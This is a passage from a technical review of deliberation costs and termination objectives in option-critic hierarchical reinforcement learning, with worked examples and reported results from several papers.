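The margin η is added to the advantage, which is a difference in value, so its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the running option has an advantage A of −0.015 and η is 0.02. Then A + η is +0.005, β falls, and the agent keeps the option. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the advantage becomes −0.15 and A + η becomes −0.13. β then rises and the agent drops the option, even though the task and the best way to play it haven't changed. To restore the old behaviour, the designer would have to raise η to 0.2.

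*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* points out that the scale of returns also changes as an agent learns. Early on, returns are low and the critic's value estimates differ little between options, so even a small η can outweigh the differences. As these differences grow, the same η has less effect. A fixed charge is therefore likely to discourage switching most strongly early in training, when the agent has learned little about its options.

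Ammoura and colleagues used fixed charges in two environments with very different rewards. In their version of Four Rooms, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Charges of 0.005 and 0.01 lengthened options from an average of 1.46 steps to 1.73 and 2.33. The agents did not reach the goal any faster. They took an average of 33.0 and 30.2 steps, compared with 26.6 without a charge, but these averages varied so much between seeds that the slowdown may be due to chance.

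In their other environment, Pinball, the agent steers a ball past obstacles. It receives 10,000 for reaching the goal and loses 1 or 5 at each step, but the fixed charge was only 0.02 per termination. A thousand terminations would subtract 20, or 0.2% of the reward for reaching the goal. Ammoura and colleagues chose their values of η for good overall performance and did not run an agent without the charge in Pinball, so it isn't known whether the charge had any effect there.

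Even within one task, a single η has to separate the states where the agent should continue with an option from those where it should choose again. For an option to last through a room and end at the door, its value must fall short of the best alternative's by less than η inside the room and by more than η at the door. If the shortfall never exceeds η, training pushes the option's termination probability β towards 0 everywhere, and if it always exceeds η, towards 1.

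Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *The Termination Critic* when they ran the charged agent in a Four Rooms task. The goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes, and only the values over options had access to its position. The sub-policies and termination functions did not, so the agent had a reason to keep several options and choose between them. Even so, β tended to saturate at a constant 0 or 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried a range of charges and call the method "highly sensitive" to η. They were presenting a competing method, but their result fits how the margin works.

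### Why a single option is the cheapest solution

If one option has a β of 0 everywhere and the others have a β of 1, that option runs for the rest of the episode once it starts. This outcome, single-option dominance, can be the exact optimum of the charged objective, so it can occur even when η is well tuned and training has no mistakes.

Suppose one option's sub-policy can represent the best policy for the whole task. This is often a mild assumption, because in most of these agents every option can start in any state and observes everything an agent without options would. Let R* be the highest expected reward any agent can get, and let N be the number of terminations.

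1. No agent can score above R* on the charged objective E[R] − η · E[N], because its reward is at most R* and the charge is never negative.
2. An agent that starts the flexible option and keeps β at 0 everywhere earns R* and pays nothing, so it reaches this ceiling.
3. An agent that sometimes terminates pays something. It scores below R* even if it plays perfectly.

Any charge η above zero breaks the tie between long and short options in favour of an agent that never uses its hierarchy.

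The original limit on deliberation does not have this effect. A hierarchy that earns R* within the limit k ties with the single option, because staying further below k earns nothing extra. The multiplier in a Lagrangian measures how much more reward a slightly higher limit would allow. The single option already earns R* with no terminations, so raising the limit would add no reward. The correct multiplier is therefore zero, and any positive η penalizes deliberation too much.

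The result changes if no single option can handle the whole task. Suppose the best single option earns 0.82, while two simpler options together earn 0.90 with five terminations per episode. At η = 0.01, the pair scores 0.85 and beats the single option. At η = 0.02, it scores 0.80 and loses to it. A hierarchy scores higher than a single option only if it adds more reward than η times the number of terminations it needs. Murphy also notes that the charge can leave the agent with a suboptimal policy, though it may help the agent learn faster.

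Whether single-option dominance is gaming depends on the purpose of the charge. If the designer only wants to save deliberation, an agent that never deliberates and loses no reward is ideal. But Harb and colleagues define good options as those that let an agent learn and plan faster. The objective they maximise includes only reward and a count of terminations, so a single option can be perfect on both without helping the agent learn or plan faster.

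This makes the Amidar result harder to interpret. If one option could have played the game just as well, the agent with several sensible options had not reached the best score on its own objective, even though designers like the result. Specialised options might keep an agent at such a suboptimal point, because each plays badly outside its usual situations and the agent gains more than η by switching away from it. Nobody seems to have checked whether such options survive much longer training.

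### Two options in simulated locomotion

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* partly tests the argument. It combines option-critic and a fixed charge with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a training method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agents controlled bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each agent had two options and trained for a million steps, and the experiments used 12 random seeds.

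On the standard tasks, the agent has to learn a gait that moves it in one direction as fast as possible. After training, it used one option to gain momentum at the start of an episode, then switched to the other for the rest of the episode. This is close to single-option dominance, with one change of option per episode.

The remaining task put solid, slippery blocks in the path of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which had to jump over each block or slide across it. The agent used one option to hop along when no block was near and both options to get past a block. Passing a block required a score of about 1,200, and only the agents with options reached it.

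Both results fit the argument. A steady gait is one skill, so a second option adds little once the robot is moving. On the ice-block task, the PPO agent without options never got past the blocks, so a second option could add far more reward than the deliberation cost of its terminations. A single sub-policy might still be able to represent the solution, because the agent may have failed only for lack of training beyond a million steps.

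But the charge may not have caused one option's dominance on the standard tasks. The PPO agent learned a stochastic policy over options, which gives the preferred option a positive advantage even without a charge. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to count the steps each option runs at several values of η, including zero. The paper describes option usage in words but doesn't give these counts.

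Reward scaling also weakens the comparison with plain PPO. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* divided all rewards by ten only for the agents with options, which made the termination gradient more stable but also made any given η ten times as large relative to the rewards. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from the scaling rather than the second option.

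Later papers also found one option dominating in related agents. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) reports that one option quickly takes over the whole task when option-critic runs in MuJoCo. *DAC* (2019) suggests that an agent learning a single task may rely on one "mighty" option and ignore more specialised ones. It also found that agents with and without options performed about equally well on four robot simulation tasks when both used PPO. These results show that dominance is common, but they do not isolate the effect of a charge.

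The early advantage over plain PPO also looks less certain now. *SOAP-RL* (2024) compared several methods on ten Atari games and six MuJoCo tasks and found PPO option-critic significantly less stable to train than plain PPO. The paper suggests that the agent ignores information about its past options when it chooses the next one. It also notes that each extra option adds a sub-policy to train, which takes more data.

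### Do tasks with parts rescue the charge?

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* argues that the standard tasks, in which one option selects nearly all the actions, are poorly suited to showing a benefit because they do not divide into parts. In a task that does divide, such as the one with ice blocks, the deliberation cost produces options that a person can interpret and that help the agent. The Amidar agent, which changed options at intersections, supports the same view.

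Dividing an environment into distinct areas does not guarantee that an agent will learn to switch options between them. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) trained PPO option-critic in a MuJoCo version of Four Rooms, where the doorways are obvious places to change options. The agent reached the goal using a single option that never terminated. A second implementation of the method switched options occasionally, but it had no clear regions where options ended, and its sub-policies were similar.

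The difference may be that all four rooms need the same kind of movement, so one sub-policy can learn to steer through them all, whereas hopping along a floor and crossing a slippery block need different movements. If so, the charge preserves a division of labour when one sub-policy would struggle to learn the whole task, but does not create one just because the task has recognisable stages.

The designer still has to find the right η. In the locomotion experiments, performance did not rise in proportion to the charge, and a value that suited one task did not necessarily suit another. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* calls this tuning a problem for any method said to learn options end to end, and proposes that the agent learn η as well.

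## Deliberation costs that adjust themselves

A fixed deliberation cost η has to suit the size of the rewards, every stage of training and every state, so designers usually find it by trial and error. Two recent methods replace the hand-set number with one that the agent computes as it runs. One lowers η the longer the agent stays with an option, and the other sets η to the value the agent would lose by leaving.

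### A price that falls with time

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, keep the margin that Harb and colleagues derived but replace the constant with

η = 1 / (1 + κ)

The counter κ is meant to track how long the agent has stayed with one option. The charge starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 when κ reaches 9 and to 0.01 when κ reaches 99. As with a fixed charge, the termination probability β falls while A + η is positive, where A is the advantage of staying.

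Suppose the agent is running an option worth 0.05 less than the best one, and κ rises by one at each step. A + η is then positive for the first 19 steps, so training favours staying. From the 21st step on, training favours leaving. This is meant to stop the agent from dropping an option before it has had time to work, while still letting it leave later.

The agent cannot observe κ, because β depends only on the state. In states that the agent usually reaches early in an option, training pushes it strongly towards staying with that option, and the push is weaker in states it usually reaches late. The printed algorithm also never subtracts η from the reward, so the agent gains nothing by lowering it. A fault in the counter would distort training, but the agent would have no incentive to exploit it.

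### What the counter counts

The 2025 paper describes κ in one place as the duration of the option and in another as the number of times the agent switches. Its algorithm does neither. It changes κ only when an option terminates:

1. If the option that has just ended differs from the previous option, κ returns to 0.
2. If the two are the same, κ rises by 1.
3. The algorithm sets η to 1/(1 + κ), and the policy over options picks again.

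An option that runs for a hundred steps without stopping never changes the counter. An agent that keeps stopping and picking the same option again lowers the charge each time.

The order of the lines causes another problem. At the end of every step, the algorithm stores the current option as the previous one, even if the agent has only just picked it. After the first step of an episode, each termination therefore compares an option with itself. The two always match, so κ never resets and every termination lowers the deliberation cost, including those that lead to a different option.

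The table gives the deliberation cost at the 30th step for three patterns of behaviour. The middle column assumes that the algorithm stores the option that ended most recently, which is probably what the comparison was for.

| Behaviour over 30 steps | Algorithm as printed | Comparison repaired | κ counts steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one option without stopping | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Stops at every step and picks the same option again | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 or 1 |
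| Stops at every step and changes option | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |

As printed, the algorithm charges the persistent agent thirty times as much as the one that changes option at every step. It could push an agent towards either extreme, because stopping often lowers the charge for stopping, while an agent that rarely stops still faces nearly the full charge.

The last column uses the definition that the same researchers gave in *Flexible Deliberation Costs via Inversely Proportional Decay in the Option-Critic Architecture* (November 2025). κ is the number of consecutive steps the agent remains committed to the same option, and it returns to 0 when the agent selects a new one. This definition rewards persistence, but it doesn't specify whether picking the same option again counts as selecting a new one. If it doesn't count, an agent that deliberates at every step can be charged the same low deliberation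 cost as one that never deliberates. Repeat picks are common. In Four Rooms, the agent that Ammoura and colleagues trained without a deliberation cost picked the same option again after more than half of its stops.

The termination update has a sign error too. The first paper correctly gives the gradient a minus sign, but its algorithm adds the term, and the follow-up also leaves out the minus sign. An agent trained with the plus sign would raise β wherever it should lower it. With a deliberation cost of 1 and small rewards, that would be almost everywhere, so the agent's options would last about one step.

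Since Leal and colleagues report options that last longer than the original agent's, their programs probably used the right sign. Neither paper links to code that would confirm this or show which counter the agents used. The later definition suggests that the re-selection problem lies mainly in the printed algorithm rather than the intended method.

### A starting price of 1

The initial deliberation cost is the same in both papers, so it is part of the method. The formula could also be c/(1 + κ), where the designer chooses c. Leal and colleagues set c to 1, which avoids tuning it but still implies a particular scale of rewards.

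In a maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, every option is worth between 0 and 1, so none can be more than 1 worse than another. At κ = 0, training never favours leaving the running option, however bad it is.

The charge stays too high for some time after that. With a discount γ of 0.99, an option that reaches the goal in 30 steps is worth about 0.74 and one that reaches it in 20 steps is worth about 0.82, a gap of 0.08. Even if κ counts steps, training favours the slower option for the first 12 steps, longer than the 10 steps that switching would save.

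The agent is overcommitting, which means it stays with an option after a better one has become available. Picking an option in a small maze takes almost no computation, so the agent loses reward without saving much.

A deliberation cost of 1 may instead be too low to matter when rewards run to hundreds or thousands. Leal and colleagues tested their method mostly on tasks with rewards this large: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making two simulated robots, Ant and Half Cheetah, run forward. The table shows the average rewards from both papers, with ten training runs for each setting.

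| Task | First paper: no charge | First paper: flexible | Follow-up: no charge | Follow-up: several fixed charges | Follow-up: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 329 | 415 | 357 | 375 | 482 |
| Lunar Lander | 191 | 226 | 191 | 84 | 226 |
| Ant | 681 | 1,287 | 1,361 | 1,305 | 1,703 |
| Half Cheetah | 1,738 | 2,001 | 1,422 | 1,475 | 1,671 |

The agent with the flexible cost scored highest in every row of the tables, beating the uncharged agent by 15% to 89% in the first paper and by 18% to 35% in the follow-up. In Ant, its lead shrank from 89% to 25% when training grew from 4,000 to 7,000 episodes, which may mean that the flexible cost mainly speeds up learning there. The tables don't show how much the ten runs varied.

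The comparison with fixed charges shows that the flexible cost beats an untuned charge, but a well-tuned one might still do better. Leal and colleagues averaged the fixed-charge results over several values of η, which they don't list, to reduce the influence of any one choice. The average therefore includes values that a designer would have rejected after a trial. In Lunar Lander, the average was less than half the score of the agent with no charge.

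Leal and colleagues also ran the method in Four Rooms, where it recovered faster than the original agent after the goal moved. The options tended to continue through the doorways, where β was low, whereas in the original option-critic demonstration β was highest there. The researchers saw this as a good sign because the options weren't cut short at a subgoal. But β may be low in the doorways only because the deliberation cost is high.

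In the first paper, Leal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can come to depend too much on an option whose persistence grows quickly. They propose smoothing the rise of κ, for example with a moving average. But that would make the deliberation cost fall more slowly, and so lengthen the period in which it outweighs any difference in value.

### An agent that removes its own charge

An obvious alternative is to let the agent learn the price along with everything else. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, or OC², starts by showing why this fails. Ammoura and colleagues let a neural network or similar function output a charge C(s, o) for stopping option o in state s, with negative outputs replaced by 0. If J₀ is the expected reward without any charge, the penalised return is

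J = J₀ − E[ Σ γᵗ · β(s, o) · C(s, o) ]

The sum runs over the states in which the agent arrives with an option running. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Hold the sub-policies, the termination functions and the policy over options fixed. The charge then has no influence on where the agent goes or what it does.
2. J₀ stays the same whatever C is, so C affects J only through the subtracted sum.
3. No term in that sum can be negative. Lowering C in any state where the agent might stop raises J, or leaves it unchanged if C is already 0.
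4. J therefore reaches its highest value, J₀, when C is 0 everywhere the agent might stop.

An agent that stops ten times per episode at a charge of 0.02 per stop loses 0.2, ignoring discounting. If it halves the charge, it gains 0.1 without changing any of its actions, and if it sets the charge to zero, it recovers all 0.2.

The proof assumes fixed behaviour, but training the behaviour and the charge together doesn't solve the problem. No combination of the two can score above the best possible reward, and the best behaviour reaches that score with a charge of zero, which returns the agent to option-critic without a charge.

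This is closer to gaming than anything the option agents do with a fixed charge. An agent that stops less often to avoid η at least changes the behaviour that η is meant to change, whereas an agent that learns its own charge can score just as well by setting the charge to zero. The objective is at fault, because a charge of zero is its true optimum. Ammoura and colleagues derive this result mathematically and report no experiment in which a learned charge shrank to zero.

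A deliberation cost can adjust itself without this problem if something other than the penalised return controls it. The full Lagrangian method, for instance, fits η to the deliberation budget k, but the designer still has to set k by hand.

### Charging for the value lost by leaving

OC² trains the charge to predict a quantity that the critic already estimates. The target is the amount by which the running option beats its best alternative, or zero if it doesn't:

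y(s, o) = max{ 0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′) }, where o′ ranges over all other options

A squared-error loss pulls the charge C towards its target y. Lowering C below y increases this loss, so the agent has no incentive to remove the charge. The termination update then uses C + γA, whereas Harb and colleagues use A + η. β falls when this signal is positive and rises when it is negative.

In this example, an agent chooses between two options, X and Y, in two states. In the middle of a room, X is worth 1.00 and Y 0.98. At a door, X is worth 0.70 and Y 0.95. The table assumes that C has reached its target, that γ is 0.99 and that the policy over options always picks the better option.

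| State and running option | Target charge | A | OC² signal | Signal with fixed η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, X | 0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Room, Y | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Door, X | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Door, Y | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.03 |

The two rules differ only on Y in the middle of the room, where X is slightly better. The fixed charge keeps Y running there, while OC² stops it.

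Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every OC² signal by ten without changing its sign. Under the fixed charge, Y's signal in the room becomes −0.17, so the agent would now drop Y there too. OC² therefore removes the dependence on reward scale that makes a fixed η hard to reuse across tasks.

It also fixes the one-sided update. If an error in the critic's estimates raises X's β, that β falls again once the critic ranks X first. The protection is weakest when two options are nearly equal, because the target is then close to zero and a small error can reverse the ranking. If two options are tied for best, the signal is zero and β does not change.

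With exact values, training pushes β towards 0 wherever the charge is positive. β rises only where the running option is worse than an alternative, and there the charge is zero. If β reaches these limits, the agent never incurs a charge, except possibly at ties. It also acts the same as an agent that picks afresh at every step, because it keeps an option only when it would have picked that option anyway. Any gain in reward must therefore arise while the values are still inaccurate or β is still between its limits.

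OC² also no longer charges for deliberation. If picking an option uses computation worth 0.03, the agent running Y in the middle of the room should stay with it, since leaving gains only 0.02. But the OC² target there is zero, and the agent leaves. This hardly matters for a small network that outputs everything at once, but it would matter for agents whose upper level does more computation. Klissarov and colleagues mention planning computations and step-by-step reasoning by a language model as ways of deliberating over options. For those agents, OC² would need a separate term for the computation used in choosing, which someone would have to set.

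### Four Rooms: longer options and longer paths

Ammoura and colleagues compared OC² with an uncharged agent, two fixed charges and the flexible cost in their version of Four Rooms. Each method had the same amount of training and ten random seeds. Every method reached the goal in all evaluation episodes, so they differ only in how they reached it. The table gives averages per episode and, for the number of steps, the standard deviation between seeds.

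| Method | Steps to goal | Terminations | Changes of option | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.46 |
| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.73 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.33 |
| Flexible | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| OC² | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 2.99 |

By the usual measure, the flexible cost is very effective against option collapse. Its options last nearly nineteen times as long as the uncharged agent's, and it changes option about once per episode. But it takes 2.6 times as many steps to reach the goal. Ammoura and colleagues say the cost falls with option duration, but not how they implemented the counter. Either counter would favour long options in this task, because the algorithm as printed keeps the cost close to 1 for an agent that ends options so rarely.

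The high deliberation cost explains why the options are long, but it doesn't fully explain the long paths. An agent could follow a single well-trained option straight to the goal without triggering a charge. The flexible agent's options must have taken it off the direct route in some states, and it seldom switched out of them. So the overcommitment probably includes a training failure as well as a deliberation cost that is wrong for the task. Policy necrosis could have caused the training failure, but the experiment didn't examine the sub-policies.

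OC² produces the shortest paths, and its options last only about three steps. A fixed charge of 0.01 produces options of similar length but paths of 30.2 steps, so option length alone cannot explain the difference. OC² appears to end options at better moments, because about 74% of its terminations lead to a different option, compared with 43% for the uncharged agent.

The lead over the uncharged agent is 7.5 steps. The reported standard deviations give this difference a standard error of about 3.3 steps if the seeds are independent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The shorter paths also don't show that lasting options caused the improvement, since *When Do Options Help?* found that agents forced to stop at every step could match ordinary option-critic in a similar maze. Ammoura and colleagues say that their results don't show that the options specialised in different parts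 of the task.

### Moving the goal in Pinball

A charge that adjusts to the values should help most when the values change. To test this, Ammoura and colleagues used Pinball, a ball-steering task in which reaching the goal earns 10,000. Agents trained for 250 episodes before the goal moved, then for another 250. The comparison below uses γ = 0.999 for all three methods. The scores come from training, so they include the mistakes agents make while relearning.

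| Measure | Fixed, η = 0.02 | Flexible | OC² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before the move | 92.6% ± 10.2 | 95.3% ± 3.6 | 99.2% ± 0.4 |
| Success in the first ten episodes after it | 18.0% ± 38.2 | 15.0% ± 26.8 | 52.0% ± 27.4 |
| Success in all 250 episodes after it | 87.8% ± 6.3 | 89.3% ± 11.0 | 96.8% ± 3.7 |
| Steps per episode after it | 1,501 | 1,403 | 561 |

The main result is a success rate of 52% against 18% and 15%, but success rates vary widely between seeds. For the fixed charge, the individual rates can be worked out. Each seed contributes ten episodes, so its success rate is a multiple of 10%, and only one set of ten such rates has a mean of 18.0 and a standard deviation of 38.2. Eight seeds failed in all ten episodes, one succeeded in eight and one succeeded in all ten, so no seed performed close to the 18% average. The 34-point lead of OC² has a standard error of about 15 points,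 so a real advantage is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

All thirty agents eventually recovered, meaning that they reached at least 90% success in some window of twenty episodes. OC² was already ahead before the goal moved, when it needed 866 steps per episode and the others needed 1,458 and 1,188. Some of its later lead may therefore come from having learned better options rather than from abandoning them faster.

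The scale of the rewards makes the comparison even harder to interpret. In Pinball, the fixed charge of 0.02 is negligible, and the flexible charge, which never exceeds 1, is also tiny, since a ten-step delay halfway through a typical episode loses the agent dozens of points. Both comparison agents therefore probably behaved almost as if they had no charge. The flexible charge leads to overcommitment in Four Rooms because a charge of 1 is enormous there, but the same explanation cannot hold in Pinball. The experiment shows that OC² recovers faster than two agents with very weak charges. Testing it against charges of the right size would require a fixed η in the tens or hundreds, and an uncharged agent for reference.

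Another test changed the obstacles but kept the goal in place. In the first ten episodes, OC² succeeded every time for every seed, while the fixed charge succeeded in 87% of episodes and the flexible cost in 74%. The new layout blocked the old route, but even the weakest method succeeded in most of these early episodes, so this change was clearly easier to handle than a new goal.

Ammoura and colleagues call their conclusions descriptive and list several limits. OC² depends on the critic ranking the options correctly. When the values change, the learned charge can lag behind them and keep the agent on an option that is no longer best. The agent also computes each new target for the charge from values that already include the charge, and nobody has shown that this loop converges. Finally, the method assumes that every option can start in every state.

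### How long an option should last when the model is wrong

Neither method specifies how long an option should last. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (ICML 2026) addresses this for agents that plan with a learned model of how the world responds to their actions. Such an agent incurs a deliberation cost each time it starts an option, which favours long options. But small errors in the model add up while an option runs, making the plan worse. The paper expresses this trade-off as a commitment loss that depends on option duration, and solves for the termination probabilities that minimise it.

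A simplified version, which is not the paper's own formula, shows how the balance works. Suppose each option costs η to choose, and the loss from model error is zero at the first step and grows by e at each step after that. An option of n steps then has an average loss per step of

L(n) = η/n + e · (n − 1)/2

As the option gets longer, the first part falls and the second part rises. The loss is lowest at n = √(2η/e). With η = 0.02 and e = 0.0001, the best duration is 20 steps, which loses about 0.002 per step. Options of 5 steps lose about 0.0042 per step because the agent deliberates too often, and options of 80 steps lose the same amount because it relies on its model for too long.

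Quadrupling the deliberation cost only doubles the best duration, from 20 steps to 40, and quadrupling the error's growth rate halves it, from 20 to 10. If the model is perfect, e is zero and no option is too long, so a single option that never stops has the lowest cost.

*The cost of commitment* examines two sources of error, one of which is estimating the agent's model from limited data. More data usually means smaller errors, so in the simplified version the best duration grows as the agent learns. A fixed η cannot produce that pattern by itself, and it tends to discourage switching most strongly at the start, when the model is least accurate.

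In the other, something outside the agent's control keeps changing, and the agent observes it only when it picks an option. For example, a delivery robot might check the traffic only when it chooses a route. The longer it drives, the less the traffic resembles what it saw. If traffic drifts at random and the loss depends on the square of the mismatch, the expected loss grows in proportion to the time since the last check, as in the formula above.

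The theory applies less directly to option-critic agents, which don't plan with a model and whose sub-policies normally see the current state at every step. It still gives a reason for the flexible cost to fall with time, since the case for checking again gets stronger the longer an option has run. But the rate should depend on η and e, which don't appear in 1/(1 + κ).

OC² would have a different problem with the delivery robot. It compares option values using the information the agent has, and between checks the agent has only the old traffic data. The chosen route would still look best, so the target charge for leaving it would stay positive and β would stay low, even if the road had since become blocked.

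## Training terminations on something other than reward

All the methods described so far train the termination function β on reward, with or without a charge. Harutyunyan and colleagues found results highly sensitive to the size of the charge, and in *The Termination Critic* they train β without reward, to make each option end in a predictable place. The sub-policies and the policy over options still learn from reward.

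Their reason is that options are useful mainly because they compress information. An agent that plans with options has to consider where each one might end. It has one outcome to consider if an option always ends at the same doorway, and 100 if the option can end in any of 100 cells.

### Measuring where an option ends

The method needs an option transition model, P(e | s), which gives the probability that an option now in state s eventually ends in state e:

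P(e | s) = β(s) · 1[e = s] + (1 − β(s)) · Σ p(s′ | s) · P(e | s′)

Here 1[e = s] is 1 if e and s are the same state and 0 otherwise, and p(s′ | s) is the probability that the sub-policy's next action leads to s′. The option either ends in s or moves to s′, where it again either ends or moves on. If it is certain to end eventually, the probabilities of all end states add up to 1.

Averaging over the states in which the option starts gives its overall distribution of end states, P(e). The objective is the entropy of that distribution, which β learns to minimise:

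H = − Σ P(e) · ln P(e)

The entropy H is 0 if the option always ends in the same state and ln 100, or about 4.6, if it ends equally often in each of 100 states. Without averaging over starting states, an option could get an H of 0 from every start by ending immediately where it began.

To lower H, the agent has to know how a change in β at one state shifts the end states. The termination gradient theorem in the same paper gives the answer. It takes a simple form when β is the output of a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number ℓ (the logit) into the range from 0 to 1:

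∂P(e | s)/∂ϑ = Σ P(x | s) · ∂ℓ(x)/∂ϑ · (1[x = e] − P(e | x))

The sum runs over all states x. Training makes the option end in e more often by raising β at e and lowering it at states from which the option could still reach e.

Suppose an option starts in cell A of a corridor and moves right through B to C, where it pushes against the wall until it ends. With β at 0.5 in A and B, it ends in A with probability 0.5 and in B and C with probability 0.25 each. Raising ℓ(A) changes the probability of ending in C at the rate 0.5 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.125, and raising ℓ(B) changes it at the same rate, 0.25 × (0 − 0.5). Raising ℓ(C) doesn't change it, because an option that reaches C ends there anyway.

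Minimizing entropy does not favor ending in C over ending in another cell, though. In this example, raising ℓ(A) lowers H at the rate 0.17, while changing ℓ(B) has no immediate effect on H. Training therefore raises β in A until the option ends there on arrival, which is perfectly predictable but useless. If β starts at 0.1 in A and B instead, the option initially reaches C with probability 0.81, and training lowers β in both cells until the option always ends in C.

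Harutyunyan and colleagues found a similar dependence in a small three-state environment. They started β at 0.5 in two states, and in the third they varied both its starting value and how strongly the environment drew the agent there. Training concentrated terminations in the third state unless its β started too low.

### Four Rooms and the planning test

The main experiment used the Four Rooms task with eight goal locations, in which the charged agent's β tended to saturate at 0 or 1. The agents saw the maze as an image from above. Options trained for predictability each ended in a small region, or in some cases several, and had a low β elsewhere. The agent with these options also learned faster than the charged agent throughout training.

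Harutyunyan and colleagues averaged the learning curves over every setting they tried, varying the charge for the agent with a charge and the learning rate for β for the Termination Critic. The Termination Critic therefore did better than a charge when neither was tuned, but the curves don't show how it would compare with a charge that suits the task.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested whether options with predictable endings help an agent plan. They built sets of four options by hand, varying where the options led and how tightly their endings clustered there. They added each set to the primitive actions and, for each possible goal, ran ten rounds of value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly improves its estimate of every state's value. Sets with more predictable endings generally produced better plans. The options the Termination Critic learned did about as well as the better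 sets with randomly chosen destinations, while those the charged agent learned were only slightly better than primitive actions alone.

### Two ways to satisfy the entropy objective trivially

The entropy H is 0 for any option that always ends in the same state, whether that state is a doorway or a dead-end corner. H is also computed separately for each option, so four options that all end in the same corner get a perfect score. The planning test suggests that an arbitrary destination can still be useful, but each option in its random sets had a different destination, and the entropy objective doesn't reward such differences. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw some diversity emerge anyway because the goal kept moving, and they mention an explicit diversity term as a possible addition.

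The other trivial solution is an option that never ends. All its P(e) are then 0, so the formula for H also gives 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an option can reach some state where β is above 0 from every state. They say that how to guarantee this during learning is an open problem, although their agents did not collapse to this solution.

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so in theory the assumption can hold even for options that last far longer than an episode. In practice the agent has to estimate P(e) from the endings it sees. Suppose an option ends in only 1% of episodes, equally often in each of 100 cells, and the agent counts the other 99% as no ending. Each P(e) is then 0.0001 and the formula gives 0.09, compared with 4.6 for an option that always ends, equally often in each of the same cells. An agent that optimised this estimate would learn to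 stay with one option, just as it might under a charge on termination.

Both solutions are true optima of a badly set objective, the first under the exact formula and the second once the assumption fails.

### Rewarding different end states

Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, a revision of *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic*, add the missing diversity term. They train β to maximise the mutual information between the option and its end state, given the start state:

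I = H(end | start) − H(end | start, option)

The first term is large when options that start in the same place end in different places, and the second is small when each option's ending is predictable. If all options end in the same corner, both terms are 0, so I = 0.

With four options, the mutual information I is at most ln 4, or about 1.39. It reaches this value when the agent picks all four equally often and the start and end states together reveal which option ran. The end regions can still be large. If the agent picked two options equally often, and one ended anywhere in the left-hand rooms and the other anywhere in the right-hand rooms, the mutual information would reach its maximum for two options, ln 2.

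Estimating a probability for every end state is hard in large environments, so Kanagawa and Kaneko train a classifier to predict the option from its start and end states. Training raises the termination probability β in a state where the classifier would assign the running option a higher probability than it does at the state where the option actually ended. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the difference of their logarithms is +0.69, so β rises.

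In a grid version of Four Rooms, two nearby goals give a reward of 1 and a distant one gives 2. Over ten trials, the infomax agent usually found the distant goal, option-critic agents occasionally did, and an agent without options never did. In a simulated-physics version, the infomax agent found the best goal in four of five trials.

Kanagawa and Kaneko also changed how the agent picks options and estimates advantages, so they gave a comparison agent the same changes but trained its termination function β on reward. The infomax agent beat it in both versions of Four Rooms, but the two did equally well in a billiards task where the goals moved every million steps. The infomax agent performed significantly worse with eight options than with two, four or six.

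They left the Termination Critic out of the comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results with their own implementation. Either implementation could be at fault, but the failure makes the original results less certain.

### Rewarding different behaviour

*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* aims at single-option dominance. It argues that reward-trained termination suppresses the weaker option before the agent has explored it properly, so only the stronger one keeps improving. The remedy uses a bonus b(s), which measures how differently the options would act in state s. The agent learns from a mixture of reward and bonus:

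(1 − w) · R + w · b(s)

Here w is the weight on diversity. β is trained to maximise its own objective, the average of β(s, o) · D(s), where D(s) is the bonus in s after subtracting the average bonus in recent experience and dividing by the standard deviation. Options should therefore end where they differ more than usual.

Suppose the bonus is 0.2 in three states and 1.0 in a fourth. D is then about −0.58 in the first three and +1.73 in the fourth, so β falls in three states and rises in one. Because D averages to 0, training cannot push β in the same direction everywhere. But D does not depend on the size of the differences between bonuses. D would have the same values if the fourth bonus were 0.201, and the agent would learn to end options there even though the options' behaviour barely differed.

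In FourRooms, the new agents, with four options, learned about as fast as ordinary option-critic agents until the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. They then recovered almost 70 steps faster, averaged over 300 runs. In MuJoCo tasks with two options and 20 runs, they kept both options in use, which ordinary option-critic did not. They also scored higher than both option-critic and PPO without options, but learned more slowly at first because they had two sub-policies to train.

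The higher scores matter because an objective that rewards options for being different could keep both active without making either useful. But part of the improvement came from the bonus alone, since a version that added it to the reward and left β's training unchanged also beat option-critic.

Results on changing tasks were more mixed. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end, *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* removed the more visited goal after 200,000 steps. Ordinary option-critic recovered better at first, but the diversity-enriched agent performed better by the end. Its options ended mainly in the stem of the T, before the agent had to choose a side, and a single option then took it to the goal.

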